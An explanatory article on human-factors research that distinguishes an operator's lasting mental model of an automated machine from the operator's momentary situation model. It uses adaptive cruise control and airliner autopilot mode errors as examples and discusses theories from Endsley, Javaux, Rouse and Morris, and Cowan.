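# Mental models and situation models: how what people know about an automated machine shapes what they understand in the moment

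## Background: operators, automated machines and two kinds of knowledge

A driver on a highway has switched on adaptive cruise control (ACC), a car system that holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. She knows that ACC relies on a forward-facing sensor, follows at a distance she can choose, and may fail to detect a motorcycle. These facts stay the same from one drive to the next. She also understands what her own car is doing right now. ACC is on, the set speed is 70 miles per hour, the car is doing 62 because of the van in front, and it will speed up once the van leaves the lane. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call her lasting knowledge a *mental model* and her understanding of the current situation a *situation model*.

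The two kinds of knowledge can go wrong separately. Suppose adaptive cruise control (ACC) does not react to a slow motorcycle in the lane ahead. One driver brakes late because she was looking at her phone and never saw the motorcycle. Another saw it the whole time, knew that ACC was on, and waited for ACC to brake. The two late reactions look the same from outside the car. A warning light might have helped the first driver, but it would have done little for the second, who was already watching the motorcycle and did not know that ACC might fail to react to it. On the two-layer account, people build the situation model out of the mental model, so a fault in stored knowledge can lead to a wrong prediction even when the person is looking at the right thing.

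### Adaptive cruise control, modes and supervision

ACC is a useful example because it is common and fairly simple, yet still confuses a fair number of the people who have it. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government, found that 10 of 14 assistance features were on more than half of model-year 2023 vehicles. The figure for ACC was 68 percent, according to Collision Repair Mag. In *I don’t know if I use it* (2026), Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker report that 6.4 percent of 838 licensed drivers surveyed said they did not know whether they used ACC, compared with 3.7 percent for lane-keeping assistance and 2.6 percent for lane departure warning. They suspect that drivers are confused by brand names such as "Smart Cruise" and by ACC's resemblance to ordinary cruise control. These percentages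 don't include drivers who gave a wrong answer without realising it.

The controls show some of what a driver might be unsure about. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, put a version of the 2019 Toyota RAV4's ACC into a driving simulator. Quickly pressing the button at the end of a lever turns the system on, and pushing the lever down sets the speed. A button on the steering wheel changes the following gap between long, medium and short. Touching the brake puts ACC into standby until the driver pushes the lever up to resume. Holding the lever button down turns on standard cruise control instead, which keeps the set speed regardless of what is in front.

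Off, standby, active ACC and standard cruise control are *modes*, settings of an automated system that determine how it responds to the same input. Suppose a slower car is 100 meters ahead. With ACC active, the driver's car slows down. With standard cruise control, it continues at the set speed. In standby, neither system controls the speed. Keeping both feet off the pedals is reasonable with ACC active but dangerous with standard cruise control. A driver who does so in standard cruise control because she thinks ACC is active commits a *mode error*, an action that suits the mode she believes is active but not the actual mode.

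Gaspar and colleagues divide the driver's task along the same line as the two layers. The driver has to understand what the system does in each mode, including its limits, and recognize which mode it is in now. They say it is unclear whether mode confusion comes from poor understanding or poor perception. The long button press shows why this is hard to settle, since either problem can leave a driver with the same false belief that ACC is on. One driver knows about the long press but doesn't notice that she held the button too long. Another never learned about it, so she sees a cruise-control symbol on the dashboard and concludes that ACC is on. A careful look at the dashboard would probably correct the first driver's mistake, because she knows what the symbols mean, but it wouldn't help the second driver, who never learned that there are two kinds of cruise control.

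ACC leaves the driver to *supervise*, which means watching the machine, noticing when it cannot handle a situation, and stepping in. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places ACC at Level 1 on the industry's standard scale, which runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). The scale assigns roles by how the system is designed, not how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road with ACC on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states that a person using such features must supervise them constantly and must steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires, even with her feet off the pedals. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, also includes the duty to supervise.

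Someone supervising an automated machine needs some idea of what it is about to do, because if she waits until it has visibly failed, she may have no time left to act. Pilots using an autopilot and operators in a power-plant control room are in the same position, so research on them can also apply to cars.

### The two layers defined

From here on, *mental model* means what a person has stored in long-term memory about a machine's purpose, how it works, what it can do and where it fails. *Situation model* means a person's current picture of a particular machine in particular circumstances, including its present state and the states the person expects next.

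In 2000 Mica Endsley, an engineer whose work on pilots shaped much of this field, used a car engine to illustrate the difference between a mental model and a situation model. A driver may know that engines burn fuel, turn faster when she presses the accelerator and overheat if the cooling fails. This general knowledge is her mental model. Her situation model is what she believes about this engine now, including its speed, fuel level and temperature. She cannot work out the current temperature from her general knowledge, so she has to read the gauge, and the reading is of little use unless she knows what temperature is too high.

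In research on reading, Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, made a similar distinction using the philosophical terms *type* (a general kind) and *token* (a particular instance of it). For example, most people have a schema, a stored representation of a stereotypical situation, for restaurant visits. It covers who is there, what objects are around, how a visit starts and ends, and what happens in between. A situation model represents one visit, such as lunch with K. at Chez Pierre on a Thursday in October 1997. Following van Dijk and Kintsch, they add that people use schemata as building blocks for situation models. Similarly, a driver's general model of ACC includes some following gap, while the situation model specifies that the ACC in this car has a medium gap, at 62 miles per hour, behind a white van. Filling in the general model with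 current values is called *instantiation*.

Researchers disagree about whether a mental model is simply a schema for machines. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, cites some authors who treat the two as functionally identical. It also cites Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who describe a schema as a static data structure and a mental model as something a person can "run" to get a prediction. A supervisor needs a mental model mainly for such predictions. The driver wants to know what ACC will do when the van turns off, and a list of ACC's typical features doesn't tell her unless she can work forward from it. Mental models change slowly, according to the same review, but a situation model has to change every time the van brakes.

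Endsley's own central term is *situation awareness*, which means perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding their meaning and projecting their near future. She divides it into three levels and holds that each level is necessary for the next:

- Level 1, perception. The driver sees the ACC symbol, the set speed of 70, the actual speed of 62, and the van.
- Level 2, comprehension. She understands that ACC is following the van and that this is why the car is below its set speed.
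- Level 3, projection. She expects the car to accelerate toward 70 as soon as the van takes the exit, perhaps just as the road starts to bend.

The driver can see everything at Level 1 on the dashboard or through the windshield. The acceleration at Level 3 has not happened yet, so she can predict it only by combining what she sees with what she already knows about ACC. Endsley equates situation awareness with the situation model.

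### Where the ideas came from

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. By the mid-1960s, engineers who studied manual control, the skilled steering of a machine by hand, had adopted the idea because they had to assume something about what an operator knew of the machine to calculate how well the operator would perform. Automatic controllers then took over more of the steering. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) reports that operators were increasingly monitoring automatic systems to detect, diagnose and compensate for failures, and that "supervisory" was replacing "manual" in the field's vocabulary.

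A 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens suggests that this shift affects what people know. One group trained by controlling a system by hand and the other by monitoring automatic control, and then both groups monitored. The manually trained group did better, even though they could no longer feel the control stick. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models. Rouse and Morris consider such evidence indirect, because monitoring scores also depend on what people perceive and how they carry out a response.

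Rouse and Morris were also unhappy with how loosely their colleagues used the term "mental model". Veldhuyzen and Stassen had written in 1977 that mental models are the basis for estimating the state of a system, choosing control actions, checking whether those actions worked and understanding surprises, which is more or less everything an operator does. With a term that broad, researchers can conclude only that people need knowledge to do their jobs. Rouse and Morris instead defined mental models by function, as the mechanisms by which people generate descriptions of a system's purpose and form, explanations of how it functions and of its observed states, and predictions of its future states. They conceded that this does not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general, but the definition is still useful for the two-layer account because it distinguishes a mechanism from what it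 produces. An explanation of why this car is slowing now, or a prediction of what it will do in the next five seconds, is close to what other researchers were by then calling a situation model.

Those other researchers studied reading. Until the early 1980s, many psychologists took understanding a text to mean storing and retrieving a representation of the text. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch argued in 1983 that readers also build a representation of the situation the text describes. Zwaan and Radvansky explain the difference with an older experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks. Some participants heard about three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath *them*. They often claimed later to recognize a sentence in which the fish swam beneath *it*, meaning the log. Participants who had heard about turtles *beside* the log rarely made that mistake. The wording changed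 by one pronoun in both cases, but if the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log. The two sentences then describe the same scene, which is apparently what people had remembered.

Stored knowledge strongly affects this process. Schneider and Körkel gave schoolchildren a text about a soccer match, and third-graders who were soccer experts recalled 54 percent of its idea units, compared with 42 percent for seventh-graders who were novices. Zwaan and Radvansky interpret this to mean that the young experts could assemble a situation model from knowledge they already had, while the novices had to build one nearly from scratch. The result illustrates the two-layer account, but an operator has a harder task than these readers because her situation keeps changing while she works it out, whereas the match was already over and misunderstanding it had no consequences for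 the reader.

Endsley combined these ideas for people in charge of moving machines, in her 1995 theory of situation awareness and her 2000 paper with the engine example. In 1997, Richard Mogford similarly distinguished an air traffic controller's underlying mental model from the controller's awareness of the traffic at a given moment. Stanton and Young, in *A Proposed Psychological Model of Driving Automation*, took both concepts from aviation and applied them to cars. A central question for them is how aware the driver is of the automatic system's state and its effect on the vehicle's path, and they hold that this awareness depends largely on an accurate model of the world.

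### The naming problem

Writers use "mental model" in different senses. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that two influential books called *Mental Models* came out in 1983. One, a collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, covers people's understanding of particular physical topics such as heat, electricity and falling objects. Such understanding lasts, so it fits the definition above. The other, by Philip Johnson-Laird, sets out a general theory of reasoning and language. In his theory, a mental model is a representation that a person builds in working memory while thinking something through, and may forget a minute later. For example, someone who is told that a van is ahead of a car and a motorcycle is ahead of the van imagines the three in a row and sees that the motorcycle is ahead of the car. To test a conclusion, she looks for another arrangement that fits the premises but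 makes the conclusion false.

So Johnson-Laird's mental model belongs to the momentary layer. Zwaan and Radvansky treat his term and van Dijk and Kintsch's "situation model" as names for the same kind of representation. But writers on automation often cite Johnson-Laird for the opposite usage. Gaspar and colleagues list his 1983 book among their sources for mental models as an operator's knowledge of a system, and *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites it in support of "long-term knowledge structures".

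Driving researchers also distinguish between *general* and *applied* mental models, terms that Bobbie Seppelt and Trent Victor used in 2020. In *From Concept to Action* (2024), Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth describe the general mental model as what a driver has learned, from theory and practice, about a vehicle's goals, processes, structures and limitations. It influences what she perceives by directing her attention, and what she perceives activates the applied mental model, which they identify with situation awareness. They add that the two models may not match. (They also list a *conceptual* mental model, a precise and complete representation of the vehicle with all its sensors and actuators, which few drivers could have.) Some researchers, however, use "applied" for the more detailed knowledge that a driver gains by meeting concrete situations on the road. That knowledge belongs to the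 lasting layer because it stays with her after the trip.

The table translates the main vocabularies into the one that the following sections use.

| Usage | Lasting layer | Momentary layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From here on | mental model | situation model |
| Endsley | mental model | situation model, or situation awareness |
| Zwaan and Radvansky | schema (type) | situation model (token) |
| Johnson-Laird | general knowledge | mental model |
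| Seppelt and Victor, as Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth explain them | general mental model | applied mental model |
| Gaspar and colleagues | understanding of functions and limits | recognition of the current mode |

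## The mental model: what a person stores about a machine

### Describing, explaining and predicting

A driver's knowledge of ACC fits Rouse and Morris's definition of a mental model because it lets her describe the system, explain it and predict what it will do. The system's purpose is to spare her constant small pedal adjustments, and its form is the lever, the gap button, the dashboard symbols and the sensor at the front of the car. She can explain how it functions if she knows that the sensor measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and that the system cuts power or brakes when the gap gets too short. She explains its present state when she attributes the speed of 62 miles per hour to the slow van, and she predicts its future state when she expects the car to speed up once the van has gone.

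The driver bases her prediction on a stored rule, such as "ACC returns to the set speed when the lane clears", which she applies to whatever is in front of her. She may remember the rule from seeing this happen many times, or she may work it out from what she knows about the sensor and the set speed. Rouse and Morris count both kinds of knowledge as mental models. Both give the same prediction when she is behind a van, but memory alone gives her little basis for a prediction when she is behind a low, empty trailer of a kind she has never followed before.

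A National Academies report, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, gives a narrower definition that covers only the second kind of knowledge. It distinguishes a mental model from a memorized sequence of actions and from a set of methods for reaching a goal. Many users of one 1980s computer system, for example, could print a file only by typing two lines of near-nonsense that they had learned by heart, with no idea what the commands did. Under this definition, a person has a mental model only if she knows the system's parts and how they affect one another well enough to try out an action in her head before doing it. The report also leaves out knowledge of purpose and form, which it describes as shallow and unhelpful for performing a task.

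That seems too strict for ACC. A driver who thinks its purpose is to prevent crashes will expect it to brake hard in an emergency, even if she has no theory of how the sensor works. So the broader definition is better for supervisors, who need to know what a machine is not meant to do.

### The machine, the manual and the user

In a chapter of the 1983 Gentner and Stevens collection, the psychologist Donald Norman distinguished four things: the machine; the *conceptual model* of it, which designers or teachers devise to be accurate and consistent; the user's mental model; and the researcher's model of that mental model, which is a reconstruction. A researcher who scores drivers' answers against the owner's manual is comparing her reconstruction with the conceptual model, and either could be wrong.

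A pilot's mental model can match the operations manual perfectly and still be wrong about the aircraft, because the manual itself can be wrong. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) tried to write down the rules by which a Boeing 737's autopilot changes modes. He found the operations manual sometimes incomplete, incoherent or erroneous, so he also had to use the maintenance training manual, interview instructors and a maintenance engineer, and spend time in a simulator.

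Norman observed that users' mental models are incomplete, that people have only a limited ability to run them, and that the models are unstable because people forget details they haven't used for a while. People also confuse their models of similar machines, and their models contain superstitions. For example, some people he watched using calculators pressed the clear key several times when once was enough. The extra presses took almost no effort and saved people from remembering what each calculator needed.

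A person can also hold a correct idea and a wrong one at the same time. Rouse and Morris cite three studies in which physics students, even after college-level teaching, still held beliefs about motion that Newton had overturned, such as that a moving object must have a force pushing it. Rouse and Morris suggest that such beliefs survive because everyday life rarely contradicts them. The same could easily happen with ACC. A driver may be able to recite the manual's warning about motorcycles and still feel, after years of following cars and trucks, that ACC brakes for whatever is ahead.

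### Which details a model can safely lose

An incomplete model can still be a good one. Nobody could remember every state of a modern autopilot, and most differences between those states don't affect what the operator should do. In 1987, the engineering psychologist Neville Moray expressed this idea mathematically, borrowing from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. He proposed that an operator's mental model is a *homomorphism* of the machine, a simplification that treats several states as one but preserves how one state leads to the next.

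Odd and even numbers are a simple example. Someone who is told only that a number is odd has lost nearly everything about it, yet she can still predict that adding another odd number will give an even one. Similarly, let *f* be the rule by which the machine moves from state *s* to its next state after an input *u*. Let *h* be the simplification, which turns each machine state into a state of the mental model, and let *g* be the rule by which the person predicts the next state of her model. The simplification is a homomorphism if, for every state and input,

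*h*(*f*(*s*, *u*)) = *g*(*h*(*s*), *u*).

The left side is the person's simplified version of the machine's actual next state, and the right side is the next state she predicts from her simplified version of the current one. If the two sides always agree, the details she left out never lead her to a wrong prediction. If they disagree for even one input, she has merged two states she needed to keep apart. The table gives some examples for ACC.

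| Two states of the machine | Stored as | When the difference shows | Is the merge harmless? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a van; following a sedan at the same speed and distance | "following" | Never, as far as the driver's speed goes | Yes |
| Holding 70 uphill with more engine power; holding 70 on the flat with less | "holding speed" | In fuel use, but not in speed | Yes |
| Off; standby | "not controlling speed" | When she pushes the lever up, which resumes ACC only from standby | Only if she leaves the lever alone |
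| ACC active on an empty road; standard cruise control on an empty road | "cruise is on" | When she catches up with a slower car | No |
| Car ahead, which the sensor has detected; motorcycle ahead, which it has missed | "vehicle ahead" | When the gap gets too short | No |

The two dangerous merges look harmless most of the time. On an empty road, ACC and standard cruise control both hold 70, so a driver who has merged them can make correct predictions for hours. She finds out about the difference only when she needs to know it. Moray saw this as a general drawback of simplified models. They take less effort to use in normal running, but when something unusual happens, the operator may need the information she has discarded.

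A good simplification can be a sign of skill. Rouse and Morris cite a study by Falzon in which air traffic controllers thought about aircraft in terms of the separations between them rather than their positions. Many arrangements of aircraft have the same separations, so the controllers ignored a lot of information, but they kept what they needed to prevent collisions.

People sometimes merge two states of a machine because the display doesn't distinguish them, rather than because of what they remember. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives the example of a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver can't tell a slow leak from no leak. If the light is unreliable, she also can't tell whether there is enough fluid. She would need a better gauge to tell these states apart, because more training wouldn't help.

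Moses and Shamo accept that an operator's knowledge of a complex system will be incomplete, but they say that satisfactory knowledge must be *sound*, meaning that what she thinks she knows is true, and *adequate*, meaning that she can always recognize when the system is behaving in a way it shouldn't. The belief that "ACC slows down for vehicles ahead" is not sound, because ACC doesn't slow down for some motorcycles. Adequacy is very demanding, because a driver would have to recognize every failure of ACC as it happened. I doubt that many drivers could, but it is a sensible target for a designer.

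### How correct training decays into a simpler model

Training can give people an accurate model that later degrades. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found surprising gaps in what experienced, proficient pilots knew about their autopilots. Javaux wanted to explain why pilots had these particular gaps. He wrote out 44 rules for just four of the 737's autopilot modes, and estimated that a pilot would have to remember more than 100, or even 200, to cover all the modes. He then proposed two ways memory shortens such a list.

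In *frequential simplification*, the less often a pilot uses a piece of knowledge, the more it fades. Pilots can forget a whole rule, such as one for a mode change they almost never see, or a single condition within a rule they use every day. For example, a pilot who wants to level off presses a switch for "altitude hold", which works only if the autopilot is not already following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Pilots level off several times per flight, nearly always with the glideslope mode off, so they stop thinking of this as a condition. They remember only that pressing the switch levels off the aircraft. On the rare approach when air traffic control asks for a level-off with the glideslope mode engaged, the pilot presses the switch repeatedly with no effect.

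In *inferential simplification*, the pilot fills in a rule from similar cases. In several of the 737's climb and descent modes, the autopilot starts to level off as the aircraft nears the altitude the pilot has selected. Pilots reasonably store this as a general rule and extend it to the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. In that mode, however, the autopilot levels off only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the setting of the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, suits a single autopilot. Otherwise, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude.

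The two processes reinforce each other in this case. Go-arounds are rare, so the pilot's memory of the correct rule is weak, and most go-arounds meet both extra conditions, so she has little reason to remember them. The part of the rule she still remembers is the same as what she would get by copying the general one. A driver who has used standard cruise control and ACC only on highways could make the same kind of mistake. She might assume that ACC will hold the set speed through a sharp curve, as standard cruise control does, even if her car's ACC slows down there.

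Javaux's 1998 paper describes these processes in words. For the mechanism, Mamessier and Feigh, in *Simulating the Impact of Mental Models on Human Automation Interaction in Aviation* (2013), point to his later article, *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002), in which he used Hebbian learning to update a person's memory of the rules with each experience. Hebbian learning comes from neuroscience, where it describes how a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. Its simplest textbook form is

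Δ*w* = *η* · *x* · *y*.

Here *w* is the strength of the link between two things, such as a condition and a mode change, and Δ*w* is how much it grows after one experience. *x* and *y* measure how active the two things are in the person's mind, and *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is 0.1 and both are fully active (*x* = *y* = 1), the link grows by 0.1 each time. Fifty level-offs add 5 to one link, and a single go-around adds 0.1 to another.

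This explains the weak memory of rare rules well, but the lost glideslope condition less well. That condition is satisfied at nearly every level-off, so the formula would strengthen its link unless the pilot doesn't register the condition and *x* stays near zero. That is plausible, because a mode that is off gives her nothing to notice, but it is an extra assumption. The textbook formula also doesn't include forgetting, so a modeler would need to add a term that weakens unused links. Mamessier and Feigh note that nobody has yet calibrated the parameters for pilots with real data.

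The evidence for the two processes is only suggestive. Javaux said that these processes, together with the need to chain several rules and the design of the displays and controls, explained most, if not all, of the difficulties that instructors and earlier researchers had reported. He also predicted some difficulties that instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena had not mentioned but later confirmed. This confirmation is not very independent, because he had also relied on interviews with instructors to estimate how often pilots met each rule. He called the results preliminary.

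Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, accepts Javaux's two processes but attributes most of the automation surprises in the literature to designs so bad that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. The behavior of the autopilots that he and his colleagues studied depended on changes that the pilot could not see, so even perfect memory wouldn't have helped much.

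Since experience removes conditions from people's models, it helps to know which ones they can safely forget. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) calls the simplest model that still allows safe operation a *minimal safe mental model*. For a study of the Airbus A340, Javaux asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots to rate the conditions in 268 possible mode changes from 1 (not at all important to know) to 4 (very important). For engaging both autopilots at once, they gave 3.8 to pressing each of the two buttons, 3.0 to having the airspeed within limits, and only 1.5 to the limits on pitch (nose up or down) and bank (tilt to one side). With a cutoff of 2.5, a pilot could safely forget the pitch and bank limits.

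Experts can overlook the rare combination of events that makes a condition matter. Crow and colleagues describe one on the A320. Pilots who are too high on the approach choose a steep descent and, following Airbus's advice, set the target altitude to the one they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. That altitude may now be above them. If they extend the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed drops below their current speed. A speed protection then switches the autopilot to a mode that flies the aircraft toward the target altitude, so it starts climbing when the pilots expect it to descend. This happened several times in airline service before Airbus offered a different design, in which the autopilot stays in the same mode and descends less steeply. Experts had missed this scenario, and those in the A340 study disagreed widely about some of the mode changes. Crow and colleagues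 therefore propose using a computer to compare the pilot's simplified model with the autopilot in every possible sequence of events.

### When knowing how a device works helps

Pilots and drivers could learn a machine's procedures without an explanation of how it works. In three experiments published in 1984, David Kieras and Susan Bovair tested what that explanation adds. They used a control panel with switches, buttons and indicator lights, which they presented as the controls of a weapon on the starship from *Star Trek*. One group learned the operating procedures by rote. The other group first studied a description of what was inside the device, then received the same training in the procedures.

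The group that knew about the inside of the machine learned the procedures faster, remembered them more accurately and carried them out more quickly. They were also far more likely to replace an inefficient procedure with a shorter one. In the second experiment, participants had to work out the procedures for themselves, and those who had studied the description found this much easier. That probably also explains the results of the first experiment, since someone who can work out a step doesn't have to remember it.

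The third experiment is the most useful for deciding what to teach, because it separated the parts of the description. The benefit came from specific information about how the components were connected and how power flowed between them, not from the *Star Trek* story, the descriptions of individual components or the general principles. Kieras and Bovair pointed out that a person logically needs to know the connections to infer the procedures. An explanation therefore adds little when there is nothing to infer. For example, a wiring diagram won't make a driver any better at switching ACC on if she only has to press a button and push a lever.

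This helps make sense of some discouraging results that Rouse and Morris collected. Five studies of process control, the running of industrial plants, found that teaching operators the underlying theory did not improve their performance and sometimes made it worse. Williams and Whitmore found that electronics technicians knew the most theory right after training, when they were worst at finding faults, and the least theory three years later, when they were best at it. In two studies of mathematics, students who had learned general principles were better at answering questions *about* the mathematics, while those who had learned methods of calculation were better at solving problems.

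"Understanding how it works" can mean knowing the technology inside a machine or knowing how the machine behaves in different conditions. The physics of radar won't help a driver predict what her car is about to do, but it will help her to know that touching the brake puts adaptive cruise control (ACC) into standby and that mud on the sensor can stop it from detecting the car in front.

Rouse and Morris found that training in procedures was generally at least as useful as training in principles. But they also point out that nobody can write and check a procedure for a situation nobody has anticipated, and such situations are a large part of why automated machines have human supervisors. They suggest telling trainees when and how to use a principle, or having them practice on several different systems, some unfamiliar, so that memorized steps aren't enough.

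### Why nobody can observe a mental model in full

Rouse and Morris doubted that researchers could ever completely capture a mental model. One reason is that very different models can produce the same behavior. A driver who brakes late behind a motorcycle may believe that ACC detects motorcycles, that it brakes harder than it does, or that it will sound a warning in time. A researcher could build a mathematical model on any of these assumptions and match her braking perfectly. As Rouse and Morris put it, there is only one perfect model of a machine but an infinity of imperfect ones, so a good fit doesn't show that the researcher has identified the driver's actual beliefs.

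A person's mental model may also seem faulty because the person is using different information than researchers assume. In three studies, one by Rouse, participants tried to predict the future states of a changing system. The researchers concluded that the participants' mental models gave the wrong weights to past states. Rouse and Morris later suggested that the participants might have been watching for visual patterns, such as how often the line on the display reversed direction. If so, their models could have been the best possible ones for that information.

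Asking people directly has its own problems. Air traffic controllers in one study struggled to put their picture of the traffic into words. Process-control operators in another study said they would do one thing and then did another. Someone who thinks in images may distort them by describing them, and an expert may give the answer she thinks the interviewer wants. These problems also affect questionnaires and concept maps, in which people draw how they think the parts of a system are related.

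Rouse and Morris thought that inferring people's mental models from their behavior works best when the task leaves them little choice about what to do, and that asking people about their models works best when they are consciously reasoning with them, as when solving a physics problem. Supervising adaptive cruise control (ACC) suits neither method well, because a driver has a lot of freedom over when to step in and often does so without much conscious thought.

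They also suspected that measuring a mental model changes it. They compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but made clear that the comparison was pure conjecture. For example, a driver who has never wondered whether ACC reacts to motorcycles starts to wonder when a researcher asks her. Her answer may be a guess made on the spot, and she may leave with a different mental model from the one she arrived with.

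They advised asking whether the idea of a mental model helps with designing machines and training people, rather than looking for a person's "true" mental model. An experimenter can do this without finding out everything a driver believes about ACC. For example, she can tell one group about motorcycles, tell the other group nothing, and see who brakes in time.

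## The situation model: how stored knowledge becomes an understanding of the moment

To predict what ACC will do when the van turns off, a driver has to combine what she sees with what she knows. Endsley gave the best-known account of how people do this, and researchers who study reading have a more detailed one. Stored knowledge has a large role in both accounts, but they differ on when people use it.

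### From a goal to a prediction

In Endsley's account, the process usually starts with a goal. Suppose the driver wants to get home with her feet off the pedals and without coming too close to anyone. This goal determines which mental model she uses, in this case her model of ACC. If she were trying to reach the next gas station on a nearly empty tank, she would use her knowledge of fuel consumption instead, even in the same car on the same road.

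The mental model then directs her attention. She knows ACC responds to the vehicle ahead, so she looks at the van, the ACC symbol and the set speed, and ignores the engine temperature. She is also unlikely to look for anything her model leaves out. If she never learned that mud can block the sensor, she has no reason to wonder about it on a dirty road.

Next, she matches what she sees to *prototypes*, typical situations stored along with the model. Her prototypes for ACC might include an empty road, a slower vehicle ahead, and a car cutting in. A steady gap and a speed below the set speed fit the second. If the match is good, she immediately recognizes the situation, what it usually means, and what usually happens next. Endsley thinks this is how experts understand complicated situations so quickly. If nothing matches, the driver has to reason from what she knows about the system, which takes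 longer and uses more of her limited working memory.

Observed values now fill in the model, a step called instantiation. When a value is missing, because she hasn't looked or the display doesn't show it, the mental model supplies a *default value*. In Endsley's example, an experienced pilot can estimate how fast another aircraft is flying just from knowing its type. Defaults let an expert act while a novice is still searching for information.

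Finally, the relations within the model give the values meaning, and its dynamics (the rules for how one state leads to the next) produce the projection. The table shows the result for the driver behind the van.

| Part of the situation model | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | ACC active | Dashboard |
| Set speed and actual speed | 70 and 62 miles per hour | Dashboard |
| Vehicle ahead | A van at a steady distance | Windshield |
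| Has the sensor detected it? | Yes | Default value |
| Why is the car below its set speed? | It is following the van | Relation: ACC gives up speed to keep the gap |
| What happens when the van exits? | The car speeds up toward 70 | Dynamics: ACC returns to the set speed when the lane clears |

The driver gets only the first three rows by looking. The fourth is the dangerous one because she may assume the answer without noticing. The sensor has detected the vehicle ahead thousands of times, so "yes" is a sensible default, but she may also apply it to a motorcycle. Endsley treats a person's confidence in a piece of information as part of situation awareness, so a careful driver could be less sure of this default than of a speedometer reading. But under this account, people may still forget which parts of their picture they saw and which they filled in.

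### When an alarm changes the goal

The process described so far runs from the goal down to the details, which psychologists call *top-down* processing. It can also run *bottom-up*, from something in the environment to the goal. Suppose the van brakes hard, and a chime sounds while a red warning flashes on the dashboard. The warning catches the driver's attention even though she wasn't looking for it. Her goal changes from having a relaxed drive to avoiding a collision. She now draws on different knowledge, about how hard her car can brake and whether there is room to swerve, so she checks the mirror and the next lane. Endsley holds that people have to keep alternating between the two. Someone who works only top-down will miss things her current goal gives her no reason to look for, while working only bottom-up will leave her reacting to whatever is brightest or loudest.

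An alarm changes the driver's goal but doesn't give her the knowledge she needs to achieve it. A driver who doesn't know what the chime means will look around the car for an explanation while the gap closes. Many automation failures also occur without an alarm. If the sensor hasn't detected the motorcycle, ACC gives no warning, so the driver keeps her old goal, her old mental model and its default. She would have to notice for herself that the gap is shrinking when it shouldn't be.

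Endsley's steps mostly go from the mental model to the situation model. Mogford described an exchange in both directions for air traffic controllers, in which the mental model structures the data in the controller's current picture and directs her attention, and data passing through the picture may modify the mental model. The information changes as it moves between the two models. For example, a controller sees that an aircraft is at 11,000 feet and climbing slowly, and uses her knowledge of the airspace to recognize a possible conflict with the aircraft above it. Ten minutes later, the altitude and climb rate are useless to her. Anything she retains is more likely to be a general lesson, such as that heavy departures climb slowly on hot afternoons.

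### Keeping the picture in memory

A situation model contains many values, but Cowan and colleagues (2023) define working memory as the small amount of information a person can hold in a temporarily heightened state of availability. Textbook experiments show that people lose unrelated letters or numbers from working memory within seconds if they can't rehearse them. If a pilot's picture of the situation were a list of unrelated items, most of it should be gone soon after the displays go blank.

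Endsley (1995), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, examined a method that freezes a simulation to question the operator about the current situation. Experienced pilots could still answer five to six minutes after the freeze, without the loss she would have expected if they had held the information only in working memory.

She explained this with a theory by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. His *An Embedded-Processes Model of Working Memory* (1999) describes three layers, each inside the last: long-term memory, the part of it that is active, and the part of the active memory that is in the focus of attention. Older theories treated working memory as a separate store into which people copy a few items. If Cowan's model is right, a driver behind a van has the current values attached to her active long-term knowledge of ACC, so she doesn't need to hold them in her head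 as a list of numbers. She can briefly turn her attention to the mirror, and the van stays available in memory because it belongs to a structure she knows well.

The psychologist Dennis Norris disputes the theory. In 2017 he argued that a person can't remember something new just by activating what she already knows. Activating her knowledge of vans doesn't represent that there are *two* vans, one ahead and one behind. Nor does activation record that this car's speed is 62 rather than 58. Instantiation means attaching particular values like these to general knowledge, so if Norris is right, activation alone can't produce a situation model. Cowan replied in 2019 that short-term and long-term memory are not separate. Norris (2019) objects that Cowan reaches this conclusion only by giving the focus of attention and the activated memory extra properties, adding an unspecified model of short-term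 memory, and calling the whole thing long-term memory.

Endsley's finding doesn't decide between them. It shows that skilled people keep situational information for longer than a simple working-memory store would allow, but another theory explains that too. In *Discourse updating*, a review of how readers revise their understanding, Richter and Singer describe *long-term working memory*, which Ericsson and Kintsch proposed in 1995. A skilled reader's situation model can be stored in long-term memory, and the contents of working memory serve as cues for retrieving the rest. More skilled readers build and use such structures better, which fits Endsley's finding because the pilots tested were experienced.

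A freeze may also be an unusually easy test of memory, because the simulated situation stops changing. Richter and Singer report that people have more trouble recalling an object after walking through a doorway into another room, even when they are no farther from it than people who stayed in one large room. A change of situation makes the old one harder to recall. A driver on a busy road faces a new situation every few seconds, while pilots in a frozen simulator face none. So the pilots' answers after five minutes don't imply that a driver who looks away for that long would still have a usable understanding of the road.

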